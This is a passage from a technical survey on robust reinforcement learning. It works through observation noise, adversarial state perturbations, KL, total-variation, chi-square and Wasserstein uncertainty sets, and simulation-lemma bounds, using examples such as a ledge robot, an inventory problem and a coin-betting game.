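| LRPG, neighbour noise as design kernel | 7.00 | 6.64 | 3.44 |
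| Hurry in zone 1 only | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Always creep | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

When the penalty for accidents is small, LRPG reduces the regret from 0.5 to about 0.4 but gives up 0.5 of return, so the robot does worse under noise than if it had ignored the noise in training. When the penalty is large, the same training helps. Knowing the true kernel improves the result further, but LRPG still does much worse than hurrying only in zone 1. It could not choose that policy with ε = 0.5, because the policy gives up 1.25 of return. With ε = 1.25 and the uniform kernel, it would hurry half the time in both aisles and earn 3.75 in the last column. LRPG makes the policy less dependent on the sensor everywhere, whereas the better policy relies on knowing that the sensor never mistakes a ramp for zone 1. Designers who have such knowledge can do better by using it, as the first view recommends.

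The neighbour-noise policy does not minimise K. The update for K is not the true gradient of K, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues note that the result minimises K only if K has a local minimum within the tolerance. Here it has none, because the best constant policy earns only 5. The policy with the lowest K within the tolerance would hurry with probabilities 1.00, 0.78, 0.06 and 0 in the four zones when the ramp reward is −1. Its return under neighbour noise is almost the same, so the difference matters little here.

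A kernel with several recurrent classes leaves more policies unchanged, including some that other noise can harm. If the design kernel confused only the two aisles with each other and the two ramps with each other, K would already be zero for the best policy and training would change nothing. The robot would then have no protection against confusion between zones 2 and 3, which would cut its return to 2.5 in the last column.

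### Noise chosen to do harm

So far the noise has been random and has not depended on the policy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) studies an adversary that knows the policy and chooses what the agent sees. In its state-adversarial model, each state s has a set B(s) of states that the adversary may show in its place. The adversary does not change the true state, so the environment responds to the agent's action as usual. If the adversary always shows the same state for a given true state, it is a noise kernel that puts probability 1 on that report.

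Finding the worst case for a fixed policy is straightforward. The value satisfies

V(s) = min over y in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|y) × Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) × [R(s,a,s') + γ × V(s')],

where R is the reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeated application converges, since the adversary's problem is itself an ordinary MDP in which the actions are the states it can show. They also bound the loss by how much the action probabilities differ between states that the adversary can confuse.

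Finding the best policy is harder, and there may be no stationary policy that is best from every state. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent can stay in one of three states or move on to the next. In state 1, moving on earns 1 and staying earns nothing. In states 2 and 3, staying earns 1 and moving on earns nothing. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states, and γ = 0.99.

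| Policy | Worst case from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin everywhere | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |

Without noise, the best policy leaves state 1 and stays in either of the other two states, which gives it a value of 100 from every state. The adversary makes this policy worthless by showing the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, so the agent stays in state 1 forever and receives no reward.

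A policy that was best from every state would need a value of 100 from states 2 and 3, so it would have to stay there at every step. The adversary can show state 1 in either of those states, so the policy would also have to stay whenever it sees state 1. But it would then earn nothing from state 1, where tossing a coin earns 50.

Rectangular uncertainty sets avoid this conflict because the agent sees the true state and can choose its action in each state separately. Here the adversary can make the agent use the same action probabilities in several states, so a change that helps in one may hurt in another. If the designer knows how likely each starting state is, there is still a policy that is best on average. With all three starting states equally likely, always staying is worth 66.7 on average and tossing a coin is worth 50.

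Memory can make a policy more robust to perturbed observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, point out that if the adversary follows a fixed rule, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, where the history of observations and actions contains clues about the true state. In their example, a small grid contains a target and traps, and the adversary can shift the agent's reported position by one square. A policy that was optimal without noise repeatedly walked into a trap, even though it was an exact table rather than a neural network approximation. A standard solver found a policy with memory that was robust to the same adversary. In simulated control tasks, they also found that networks with memory could be more robust than networks without it.

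An agent with memory also has more policies that no noise kernel can alter. Suppose the warehouse robot visits its zones in a fixed order and knows where it started. It can count its steps to know when to drive fast in the aisles and slowly on the ramps without using the sensor, so it keeps its full return whatever the sensor reports. Independence from the noise kernel requires the same behaviour in every state only when the agent has no memory.

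### Robust but useless policies

A robot that always creeps has zero regret under every noise kernel. But its return is only 5, while the best noise-free policy earns 7.0 under neighbour noise when the penalty for accidents is small. Regret compares a policy only with itself, so a policy that performs badly in all conditions can have zero regret.

This can also happen in training. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that if LRPG started to reduce K from the first step, it often converged to a constant policy that did not solve the task. Rewards in their test environments were rare, so until the agent first reached the goal, almost nothing counteracted the incentive to make the policy constant. They therefore trained for return alone during the first third of each run.

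The order of priorities matters too. Skalse and colleagues tested agents that put safety first and reward second on a grid with unsafe squares. One of their algorithms was the safest of those compared but earned no reward. LRPG puts return first, so where its guarantee holds, an agent that has learned the task cannot lose more than ε of its noise-free return in exchange for robustness. Constant policies determine only the direction in which training moves the agent within that limit. The limit does not apply to the return under noise.

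Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried using the noise disadvantage as the second objective, because many more policies have zero disadvantage than are constant. They report a better compromise between robustness and reward in small navigation tasks. However, they have no proof that this version converges, and it depends more on the designer's choice of kernel because it estimates how much reward the policy loses to one kernel's errors. They also expect that methods with a model of the system may do better than LRPG, because they can filter out noise by comparing each sensor reading with the model's prediction.

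## How different the optimal policies can be

Reasonable perturbation models can lead to different policies, so a designer cannot choose among them just for convenience. The robot on the ledge path crept under two of the four distances and hurried under the other two. But the four radii in that example were the same number in different units, so the policies might have differed only because the sets differed in size. It is easier to separate the effect of a set's size from that of its shape in a problem with a single decision.

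### The worst case under each distance

Let p be the nominal distribution over next states, v(s) the value of state s, E the average under p, and ε the radius of the ball around p. The adversary searches the ball for the distribution with the lowest expected value. Huang and colleagues give formulas that replace this search over distributions with a search over a single number.

For a total variation ball, the worst-case expectation is

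max over τ of E[min(v, τ)] − ε × (τ − v_min),

where v_min is the lowest value of any state, including states that the nominal model rules out as the next one. The adversary takes probability ε away from the best outcomes and sends it to the worst state anywhere. If the best outcome has a probability of at least ε, the result is the nominal average minus ε times the gap between the best outcome and v_min.

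For a KL ball, it is

max over η > 0 of −η × ln E[exp(−v/η)] − ηε.

The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to exp(−v/η), which is larger for worse outcomes. It can only reweight outcomes that are already possible, so it cannot lower the expected value below the value of the worst possible outcome, no matter how large the radius is.

For a chi-square ball, it is

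max over τ of τ − √((1 + ε) × E[(τ − v)₊²]),

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. This adversary also reweights possible outcomes, with factors proportional to (τ − v)₊. For a small radius, the worst case is the nominal average minus √ε times the standard deviation of the value. Huang and colleagues stress that the positive part is essential. Xu and colleagues print the formula without it, and at a radius of 4 their version values an even gamble between 12 and 9 at 7.5, which is less than either outcome.

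For a Wasserstein ball, it is

max over λ ≥ 0 of E[min over y of (v(y) + λ × d(s,y))] − λε,

where d(s,y) is the distance between states s and y. The adversary may move probability to any state but pays by distance, and λ acts as the price per metre. For each next state s, it compares leaving the agent there with moving it to a worse state y and paying for the move. Hou, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint*, build a learning algorithm on this formula. Instead of searching over transition kernels, their algorithm shifts each sampled next state towards lower value until a further shift would cost more than it gains.

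### One decision beside a ledge

Suppose action A always leads to a state worth 10. Action B leads with equal probability to a state worth 12 or a state worth 9. There is also a ledge state worth 0, which neither action reaches in the nominal model. B is worth 10.5 on average, so it is the better action if robustness is ignored.

With a total variation radius of 0.1, the adversary can send the agent over the ledge with probability 0.1 under either action. A is then worth 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 9.0, and B is worth 10.5 − 0.1 × 12 = 9.3, so B is still better.

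With a KL radius of 0.1, A is worth 10 because it has only one possible outcome, so the adversary has nothing to reweight. For B, the adversary can lower the probability of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.28, which reduces B's value to about 9.84 and makes A better.

The optimal action can differ even when the total variation ball contains the whole KL ball. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a total variation ball with radius √0.05, or about 0.224, is large enough to contain it. At that radius, A is worth 7.76 and B is worth 7.81, so B is still better. A designer who replaced the KL ball with this larger set would therefore switch from A to B.

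The difference arises because the total variation adversary can put probability on the ledge, even though the nominal model gives it none. If this adversary could only reweight possible outcomes, a radius of 0.224 would leave A at 10 and lower B to 9.83, almost the same values as under KL. The two sets therefore allow nearly the same worst case over B's own outcomes, but only the total variation set allows A's certain outcome to become uncertain.

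Even a tiny nominal probability of ending at the ledge is enough to change which action is best under KL. If the nominal model gives A a 0.001 chance of ending there, the KL adversary can raise that chance to about 0.037. A's worst case then falls from 10 to 9.63, and B becomes the better action. Under total variation with radius 0.1, A's worst case falls only from 9.00 to 8.99.

Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. For total variation and Wasserstein sets, an error in the nominal distribution changes the worst case by at most the error's total variation size times an upper bound on the values. For KL sets, their bound falls only about as fast as one over the logarithm of the inverse error as the error shrinks. A designer who uses a KL set should therefore take particular care to check the probabilities that the simulator sets at or near zero.

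Neufeld and Sester (2022), in *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*, recommend a Wasserstein set when the nominal distribution comes from historical data and future outcomes may include values not in the data. They say a KL set can be the better choice when the designer is confident about which outcomes are possible.

### Moving the ledge

The positions of the states do not affect total variation, KL or chi-square, but they can determine the choice between A and B under Wasserstein distance. Suppose the states lie on a line, with A's outcome at 0 metres, B's good outcome at 6 metres and B's other outcome at 8 metres. The radius is 0.1, so the adversary can move probability 0.1 by one metre, or probability 0.02 by five metres.

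If the ledge is 1 metre from A's outcome, the adversary can send A over it with probability 0.1, so A is worth 9.0. The ledge is 5 metres from B's good outcome, so the adversary can move only 0.02 of the probability over it. B is then worth 10.26 and is the better choice.

If the ledge is at 5 metres, it is close to B's good outcome. A is then worth 9.8 and B 9.3, so A is better, even though no value, nominal probability or radius has changed. The preferred action switches when the ledge is about 4.4 metres along the line.

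This sensitivity is an advantage if distance in the state space reflects how easily one state turns into another. For example, a robot near a drop is more likely to fall than one far away. But two positions on either side of a wall may be a few centimetres apart even though no disturbance could move the robot between them. Changing the units from metres to centimetres also changes which perturbations a given numerical radius allows.

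The designer must also choose the order of the Wasserstein distance. Order 2, which Hou and colleagues use in their experiments, takes the square root of the average squared distance, so long moves count for more. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move probability 0.01 by one metre, or 0.0004 by five. With the ledge at 5 metres, A is now worth nearly 10 and B 10.38, so B is better again.

### Three rules for ordering stock

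Neufeld and Sester compare a Wasserstein set with a KL set in an inventory problem. A shop pays for holding stock and for placing orders, and in the nominal model every level of demand is equally likely. The table shows how many units each policy orders. The KL policy comes from Liu and coauthors, who introduced the problem.

| Units in stock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
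| Non-robust | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wasserstein, radius 1 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| KL | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The non-robust policy waits until stock falls to 2 and then orders enough to bring it to 8. The KL policy reorders as soon as stock falls to 4, but only brings it to 7. The Wasserstein policy reorders at 3 and usually restocks to 8. A shop with 4 units would therefore order under KL but not under Wasserstein, and an empty shop would order less under KL. Oddly, the Wasserstein policy restocks to 7 from 2 units but to 8 from 3. This may be an artifact of the learning algorithm rather than a feature of the worst case.

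Neufeld and Sester then ran the policies for 100,000 steps under non-uniform demand, varying a parameter m that controls the shift. They show the costs only in a chart, but they write that the Wasserstein policy cost less than the KL policy for every m they considered except 5 and 6. They add that the robust policies can outperform the non-robust one when demand differs from the nominal model.

The cost comparison does not show that Wasserstein sets suit inventory problems better, because Neufeld and Sester did not match the sizes of the two sets, and a KL policy with another radius might have had the lower costs. They also proposed the Wasserstein method. The ordering rules are stronger evidence than the costs, because the two published robust policies for the same shop differ at every stock level from 0 to 4 except 2.

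### When only the radius changes

The optimal policy can also change with the radius, even under the same distance. In the ledge example, a total variation adversary lowers A by 10ε and B by 12ε. B starts half a point ahead, so it is better up to a radius of 0.25, and A is better beyond that. Under KL, the switch comes at a radius of about 0.057.

Neufeld and Sester give a fuller example, a betting game with ten coins. The player sees how many came up heads, then bets one dollar that the next throw will show more heads, bets one dollar that it will show fewer, or sits out. A tie loses the bet. The nominal model has fair coins. Under the non-robust policy, the player bets after every count except 5. Under the robust policy with a Wasserstein radius of 0.5, the player bets only after counts of 0 to 2 or 8 to 10, and with a radius of 1, only after 0, 1, 9 or 10. With a radius of 2, the player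 never bets.

The table shows each policy's total profit in dollars over 100,000 rounds. Coins biased towards heads gave nearly the same figures as coins equally biased towards tails.

| True probability of heads | Non-robust | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35,082 | 9,920 | 2,050 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 22,892 | 13,323 | 4,387 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1,567 | 16,491 | 11,091 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −18,438 | 4,554 | 15,201 | 0 |
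| 0.1 | −31,386 | −24,728 | −8,174 | 0 |

Neufeld and Sester conclude that the radius should match the degree of error the designer wants to guard against. They calculate that changing the probability of heads from 0.5 moves the distribution by ten times the change, so a ball of radius 1 covers coins with probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. By that reasoning, a designer who expects coins in this range should choose radius 1. But at 0.4, the non-robust policy earned five times as much as the radius-1 policy.

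The ball makes the player so cautious because it includes distributions that ten identical coins cannot produce. Suppose the player has just seen no heads and can bet that the next throw will show more. With fair coins, the bet loses only if all ten land tails, which happens once in 1,024 throws. An adversary with a Wasserstein radius of 2 can raise that probability to about 0.52, so the player declines a bet that is almost certain to win with fair coins. A designer who knew that the only possible error was a bias shared by all the coins could use a set containing only the distributions such a bias can produce, as the first view recommends.

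### One wind or two

When the wind is steady, the extra caution from using a rectangular set can also change the best action. Suppose the robot earns 10 for crossing two narrow stretches with drops on opposite sides, or 7 for taking a safe detour. As before, the wind causes a fall with probability 0.2 where it pushes towards the drop and is harmless elsewhere.

Under a coupled set, with the same wind on both stretches, the robot gets across with probability 0.8, so crossing is worth 8 and the robot should cross. Under a rectangular set, the probability drops to 0.64, so crossing is worth 6.4 and the robot should take the detour. If the wind is steady, the robot scores 1 point less in every case by planning with the rectangular set.

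A smaller radius does not fully solve the problem. If the designer lowers the largest fall probability on each stretch to 0.106, the worst-case value of crossing under the rectangular set is 8, which is correct. But another route might have only one narrow stretch, where the wind causes a fall with probability 0.2. That route's worst-case value would be 8.9 under the smaller set, although the true value is 8. If the detour earned 8.5, the robot would wrongly take the risky route.

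### A set that makes the agent short-sighted

Wang, Velasquez and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, include a contamination set among their examples. At each step, the environment follows the nominal kernel with probability 1 − c, and with probability c the adversary may send the agent to any state. The worst-case expectation is

(1 − c) × E[v] + c × v_min.

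With discounted rewards, this formula implies that the robust-optimal policy is the best policy in the nominal model for an agent that gives less weight to future rewards. In the robust Bellman equation, the term γ × c × v_min is the same for every state and action, so it does not affect which action is best. The remaining terms form an ordinary Bellman equation with discount factor γ(1 − c) instead of γ. With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the discount factor becomes 0.81.

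This can make the agent behave more dangerously. Suppose hurrying along the ledge path ends in a fall with probability 0.15. Without robustness, creeping is then worth 5 and hurrying 4.26. With c = 0.1, creeping is worth 2.63 and hurrying 3.21. The robot now hurries, because the adversary may throw it over the ledge whatever it does, so it has less future reward to lose by falling. Hurrying is optimal under this perturbation model, but a designer who wanted a more careful robot would have chosen the wrong set.

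### When all four distances agree

The distances do not always lead to different policies. Xu and colleagues tested all four with a radius of 0.2 on the gambler's problem, in which a gambler bets on coin flips and tries to reach a balance of 50 before going broke. If the coin favours heads, the winning side, the best strategy is to bet one unit at a time, because many small bets make the gambler more likely to reach 50. If it favours tails, many small bets make ruin more likely, and the best strategies are different.

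With a nominal heads probability of 0.6, all four sets included coins that favoured tails, and all four policies abandoned the one-unit strategy. When the nominal probability was far above 0.5, no set included such a coin, and all four policies bet one unit at a time, as the non-robust policy did. The four policies differed only at the intermediate value of 0.7.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to whether each ball includes heads probabilities below 0.5. If the adversary can change only the coin, a radius of 0.2 lets it lower the heads probability from 0.7 to 0.39 under KL, to 0.495 under chi-square and to exactly 0.5 under total variation. Under Wasserstein distance, the limit depends on the size of the bet, because losing a larger bet moves the balance further. The total variation ball also allows changes beyond the coin, including kernels under which the gambler loses the whole balance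 even after betting nothing.

The choice of distance therefore matters most when only some of the sets include a kernel that would change the agent's strategy. If one action is better by a wide margin under every kernel in every set, the designer can use any of the distances.

### How to compare sets fairly

Instead of using equal radii, a fairer comparison chooses the radii so that the sets have something in common.

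Under equal coverage, the designer lists the kernels the agent should handle and gives each ball the smallest radius that includes them all. For the gambler with a nominal probability of 0.7, including a fair coin requires a radius of 0.2 under total variation, 0.087 under KL and 0.19 under chi-square. This method requires some knowledge of the disturbance, and the same radius can cover a large change in one physical quantity but only a small change in another. Hou and colleagues used a single Wasserstein radius to train a policy to balance a pole on a cart. The policy kept the pole up longer than a standard one when the force on the cart was much stronger than in training, but both policies failed when the pole's mass exceeded 1.25.

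If one ball lies inside another, every policy's robust value is at least as high for the smaller ball, whatever the rewards. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL ball lies inside a total variation ball. The Wasserstein distance is at most the total variation distance times the greatest distance between two states, so on the eight-metre line, a Wasserstein ball with radius 0.8 contains the total variation ball with radius 0.1. But if the nominal model gives some state zero probability, no KL ball of finite radius contains a total variation ball. Even when one ball contains another, the best action can differ between them, as it did beside the ledge.

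To equalize worst-case loss across uncertainty sets, the designer picks a reference policy, such as the best one in the nominal model, and chooses a radius for each set so that this policy loses the same amount in the worst case. The sets can then differ only in the worst-case losses of other policies.

The table shows the ledge example under equal radii, equal coverage and equal loss. For equal coverage, each set is just large enough to include a fall in the probability of B's good outcome from 0.5 to 0.3. For equal loss, each set is sized so that B loses 0.75 in the worst case. Each cell gives the worst-case values of A and B, followed by the better action. The Wasserstein distance is of order 1.

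| Set | Equal radii of 0.1 | Equal coverage | Equal loss for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 9.00 and 9.30: B | 8.00 and 8.10: B | 9.38 and 9.75: B |
| KL | 10.00 and 9.84: A | 10.00 and 9.90: A | 10.00 and 9.75: A |
| Chi-square | 10.00 and 10.03: B | 10.00 and 9.90: A | 10.00 and 9.75: A |
| Wasserstein, ledge at 1 metre | 9.00 and 10.26: B | 6.00 and 9.54: B | 6.88 and 9.75: B |
| Wasserstein, ledge at 5 metres | 9.80 and 9.30: A | 9.20 and 5.70: A | 9.88 and 9.75: A |

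KL and chi-square lead to different actions at equal radii, but to the same action under both kinds of matching. They differed only in units, because B has two equally likely outcomes and the matched balls allow exactly the same probabilities for them. Both sets still disagree with total variation after matching, and moving the ledge still has an effect. Matching the sizes cannot remove these differences, because they depend on which outcomes the adversary can reach and how much of the radius it must use to reach them.

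Published comparisons rarely match the sets in any of these ways. Wang and colleagues tested a contamination set with parameter 0.4, a total variation set with radius 0.6 and a KL set with radius 0.8. They found that the robust policy had a higher worst-case average reward than the non-robust one for each set, but they did not test any policy against another set's adversary.

Huang and colleagues use one algorithm for all four balls and note that the four choices generally produce different policies. Their 2026 paper is theoretical, and they leave numerical tests for future work. They also assume that the nominal model gives positive probability density to every part of the state space. This excludes nominal models under which some outcomes are impossible, the case in which a KL adversary and a total variation adversary differ most.

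## What is still guaranteed when the assumed kernel is wrong

The choice of uncertainty set can change which action is best, but this matters only to the extent that it lowers the return. Several results bound the lost return using only the distance between the assumed and true kernels, whatever the shape of the set. The earlier results on convergence and on the form of the optimal policy do not bound this loss, because they concern only the chosen set.

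Let ΔR be the difference between the highest and lowest reward, and suppose that rewards depend only on the current state and action. Then two expected returns can differ by at most ΔR/(1 − γ), which is 10 when ΔR = 1 and γ = 0.9. A bound is useful to the designer only if it is well below this figure.

### A floor under the return

If the true kernel belongs to the uncertainty set, a policy's true return is at least its robust value, because the robust value is the policy's minimum return over that set. This holds for every policy and every set, rectangular or not.

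The hard part is ensuring that the set contains the true kernel. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) assumes that the true transition probabilities lie within a stated distance of the estimate. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) derives the condition from data, so the floor holds with a chosen probability, as with the confidence regions described earlier. Its set consists of intervals for expressions in a few shared parameters instead of a ball for each state-action pair.

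When the designer has merged similar states into groups, Petrik and Subramanian's guarantee requires only that the set contain the weights the policy actually produces. These weights are the relative frequencies of the policy's visits to the original states within each group.

The computed number must also not exceed the robust value. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025), which studies problems whose states consist of several variables, points out that some earlier methods cannot guarantee this, so the numbers they compute may not be valid floors. Value iteration meets the condition if its starting values are low enough. In the earlier run for the robot on the ledge path, which started from zero with total variation radius 0.1, each round's value is a valid floor for the policy chosen in that round. Starting from 10 instead would give 8.6 after the first round,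 which is more than any policy can guarantee.

If the true kernel lies outside the set, the return can drop below the floor. In the earlier ledge path example, if hurrying ends in a fall with probability 0.21, just above the 0.2 that the set allows, the return is 3.46 instead of the guaranteed 3.57. To know how far below the floor the return can go, the designer needs a bound on how much a small change in the kernel can affect the return.

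### The simulation lemma

This bound is called the simulation lemma. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces it to work on exploration by Kearns and Singh. Suppose the total variation distance between two kernels P and Q is at most δ in every state-action pair. Fix a policy, let V_P and V_Q be its value functions under the two kernels, and let D be the largest difference between them in any state.

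1. The immediate rewards are the same under both kernels. The values therefore differ by γ times the gap between the average of V_P under P and the average of V_Q under Q.
2. To bound the gap, first replace P with Q and keep V_P. This moves at most δ of probability, and V_P varies by at most ΔR/(1 − γ) between states, so the average changes by at most δΔR/(1 − γ).
3. Then replace V_P with V_Q and keep Q. This changes the average by at most D.
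4. Together, D ≤ γ × (δΔR/(1 − γ) + D). Solving for D gives

D ≤ γΔRδ/(1 − γ)².

If the rewards also depended on the next state, a change in the kernel would affect the immediate reward too, and the bound would lose its factor of γ.

With δ = 0.01, ΔR = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10. For the robot whose true fall probability is 0.21, the true kernel is 0.01 away from a kernel in the set, so the return is at least 3.57 − 0.9 = 2.67. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees almost nothing.

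### How much of the bound is real

Lobel and Parr show that the standard proof overstates how errors accumulate. The proof adds an error of δ at every step, so with δ = 0.01 the total after 150 steps is 1.5, although a total variation distance cannot exceed 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, which is the probability that the two distributions over states have in common. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap, so the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − δ)^t. With δ = 0.01, this lower bound is about 0.37 after 100 steps, while the standard proof gives a lower bound of 0.

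The expected rewards at step t can differ by at most ΔR times the probability outside the overlap. Adding up these differences with their discounts gives

D ≤ ΔR × γδ/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)).

The bound is a fraction γδ/(1 − γ + γδ) of the largest possible difference. If 1 − γ is the chance that the process stops at a given step, this fraction is the probability that an error with chance δ per step occurs before the process stops. The bound is therefore useful only when δ is much smaller than 1 − γ.

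The table gives both bounds for ΔR = 1. The last column applies the exact bound to two kernels that are 0.02 apart.

| γ | Largest possible difference | Standard lemma, δ = 0.01 | Exact bound, δ = 0.01 | Exact bound, δ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.53 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.80 | 3.19 | 5.51 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.0 | 49.7 | 66.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 952 |

Lobel and Parr prove with a two-state example that no smaller bound is possible. In the ledge path example, a robot earns 1 at every step and never falls in the nominal model, so its value for γ = 0.99 is 100. If it really falls with probability 0.01 per step, its value is only 50.3. A one per cent error in the kernel can therefore halve the return, and no tighter general bound can rule this out. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that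 improvement has to come from the objective used to train the simulator.

The exact bound is the best one that uses only δ, γ and ΔR, but the designer often knows more than these. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that weights the error in each state-action pair by how often the policy visits that pair in the model. An error of 0.5 in pairs that account for two per cent of the visits counts the same as an error of 0.01 everywhere.

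The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* uses the actual range of the policy's value function in the simulator instead of the largest possible range, ΔR/(1 − γ), so the bound becomes γδ/(1 − γ) times the actual range. In the warehouse with four zones, the best policy's value is 0.5 higher in an aisle than on a ramp, because the next zone is random. A change of 0.01 in the transition probabilities can therefore alter its return by at most 0.045, compared with the standard lemma's bound of 1.8. The two refinements do not combine directly, because the formula uses the visits from one kernel and the values from the other.

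### What a robust-optimal policy can lose

The simulation lemma compares one policy under two kernels, but the designer also wants to know how much performance is lost by training on the wrong uncertainty set. Take any uncertainty set that contains the nominal model and whose members all lie within δ of it. Let B be the lemma's bound, γΔRδ/(1 − γ)².

1. The robust-optimal policy earns at least its robust value in the nominal model, because that model belongs to the set.
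2. Its robust value is at least that of the policy that is best in the nominal model, because no policy has a higher robust value.
3. The robust value of the nominally best policy is at most B below its nominal return, because every kernel in the set is within δ of the nominal one.

The robust-optimal policy therefore loses at most B in the nominal model. Petrik and Subramanian use the same chain of inequalities to bound the loss from merging states. The argument does not depend on the shape of the set, but finding the robust-optimal policy may still be NP-hard. A policy whose robust value is within ε of the best loses at most B + ε. If the set leaves out the nominal model, step 1 adds another B to the bound.

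Two designers who choose different sets within δ thus get policies whose nominal returns differ by at most B, though the policies can be completely different. Suppose that hurrying along the ledge path ends in a fall with probability 0.11 and creeping never does. For γ = 0.9, the nominal return is 5.025 for hurrying and 5 for creeping. The first designer uses a total variation set with radius 0.01. The worst-case returns are then 4.81 for hurrying and 4.59 for creeping, so the robot hurries. The second designer allows the same error for hurrying but treats a fall while creeping as impossible, as a KL set would. This raises the worst-case return for creeping to 5, so the robot creeps. The two robots never take the same action on the path, but their nominal returns differ by only 0.025.

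The guarantee is weaker if the real environment is some other kernel in the set. Steps 1 and 2 still hold with the true kernel and its best policy in place of the nominal kernel and its best policy. In step 3, the true kernel and the worst one may lie on opposite sides of the nominal kernel, up to 2δ apart, so the loss can reach 2B, or the figure in the last column of the table under the exact bound.

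Ordinary training has the same guarantee. Lobel and Parr note that a policy optimised in the wrong model loses at most twice the error in value, and *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) proves a similar result for policies that a designer optimises in a simulator. The error counts twice because the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the policy it recommends. As far as these bounds show, robust training therefore does not reduce the possible regret under a kernel in the set.

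What robust training improves is the worst case. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) proves that an exactly robust-optimal policy has no loss by this measure. The nominally best policy may lose up to

2 × min(1, √2 × γ√ε/(1 − γ)),

where ε is the radius of a KL set. For γ = 0.9, this expression reaches its cap of 2 at a radius of 0.0062, far below the 0.1 in the earlier examples. The zero-loss result also requires an exact solution, and the paper acknowledges that its learned policy and disturbance only approximate one.

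All the bounds based on δ become too loose to be useful when a small radius allows a large total variation distance. Suppose the states on a path are one centimetre apart and the Wasserstein set has a radius of ten centimetres. The adversary can then shift every next state by ten centimetres, which gives a total variation distance of 1. A different bound applies if the policy's value changes by at most L per metre. Moving the next state by w metres on average then changes its expected value by at most Lw, and the same proof limits the total change to γLw/(1 − γ).

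More data may not remove the error either. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a method that fits a distribution over simulator settings to recorded data. If no setting reproduces the real dynamics, a penalty remains that converges to the error of the simulator's best approximation.

### Why no policy is best under both kernels

These results limit the loss, but no method can remove it, as an example with two kernels shows. A robot on a ridge receives a reward of 1 per step and can walk on the left or on the right. In the nominal model, it falls with probability 0.01 on either side. Under the first kernel, the left is safe and the robot falls with probability 0.02 on the right. Under the second, the sides are reversed. Both kernels are within 0.01 of the nominal model.

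The best policy under the first kernel is always to walk on the left, which is worth 10 for γ = 0.9. The same policy is worth 8.47 under the second kernel. Always walking on the right is best under the second kernel but does worse under the first, and any policy that mixes the two sides is worth less than 10 under both.

| Policy | First kernel | Second kernel | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10.00 | 8.47 | 1.53 |
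| Always right | 8.47 | 10.00 | 1.53 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 9.17 | 9.17 | 0.83 |
| Toss a coin once and keep to that side | 9.24 | 9.24 | 0.76 |

Memory helps only slightly because the robot learns that it chose the wrong side by falling, when it is too late to change. No policy can guarantee more than 9.24. In Grand-Clément's fork example, the best policy for one arrangement earns nothing under the other, but memory recovers most of the return because a wrong turn does little harm.

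The loss of 1.53 equals the exact bound for kernels 0.02 apart, so that bound cannot be improved. This holds for ordinary training because every policy has the same nominal return, which makes "always left" nominally optimal. It also holds for robust training with a total variation ball of radius 0.01 around the nominal model. The adversary can then raise the fall probability to 0.02 on both sides, so every policy has the same robust value and "always left" is also robust-optimal.

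### When the observations are wrong

For observation noise, the relevant distance is between policies rather than transition kernels. Let η be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the action probabilities of a policy π and those of the disturbed policy ⟨π,T⟩.

A single noisy decision moves at most η of probability from some actions to others. If the agent followed π without noise from then on, the values of these actions would differ by at most ΔR/(1 − γ). The noise disadvantage defined by Jarne Ornia and colleagues is therefore at most ηΔR/(1 − γ) in any state. The agent may pay this amount at every step, and the discounted sum gives

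J(π) − J(⟨π,T⟩) ≤ ΔR × η/(1 − γ)².

The bound has no factor of γ because a wrong action can also reduce the immediate reward. With η = 0.01 and ΔR = 1, the bound is 1 out of a possible 10 for γ = 0.9, and 100 out of a possible 100 for γ = 0.99. The overlap argument lowers these bounds to 0.92 and 50.3.

Zhang and colleagues give a similar bound for an adversary that chooses what the agent sees. They multiply the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities in a state and those in any state the adversary can show in its place by

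α = 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max,

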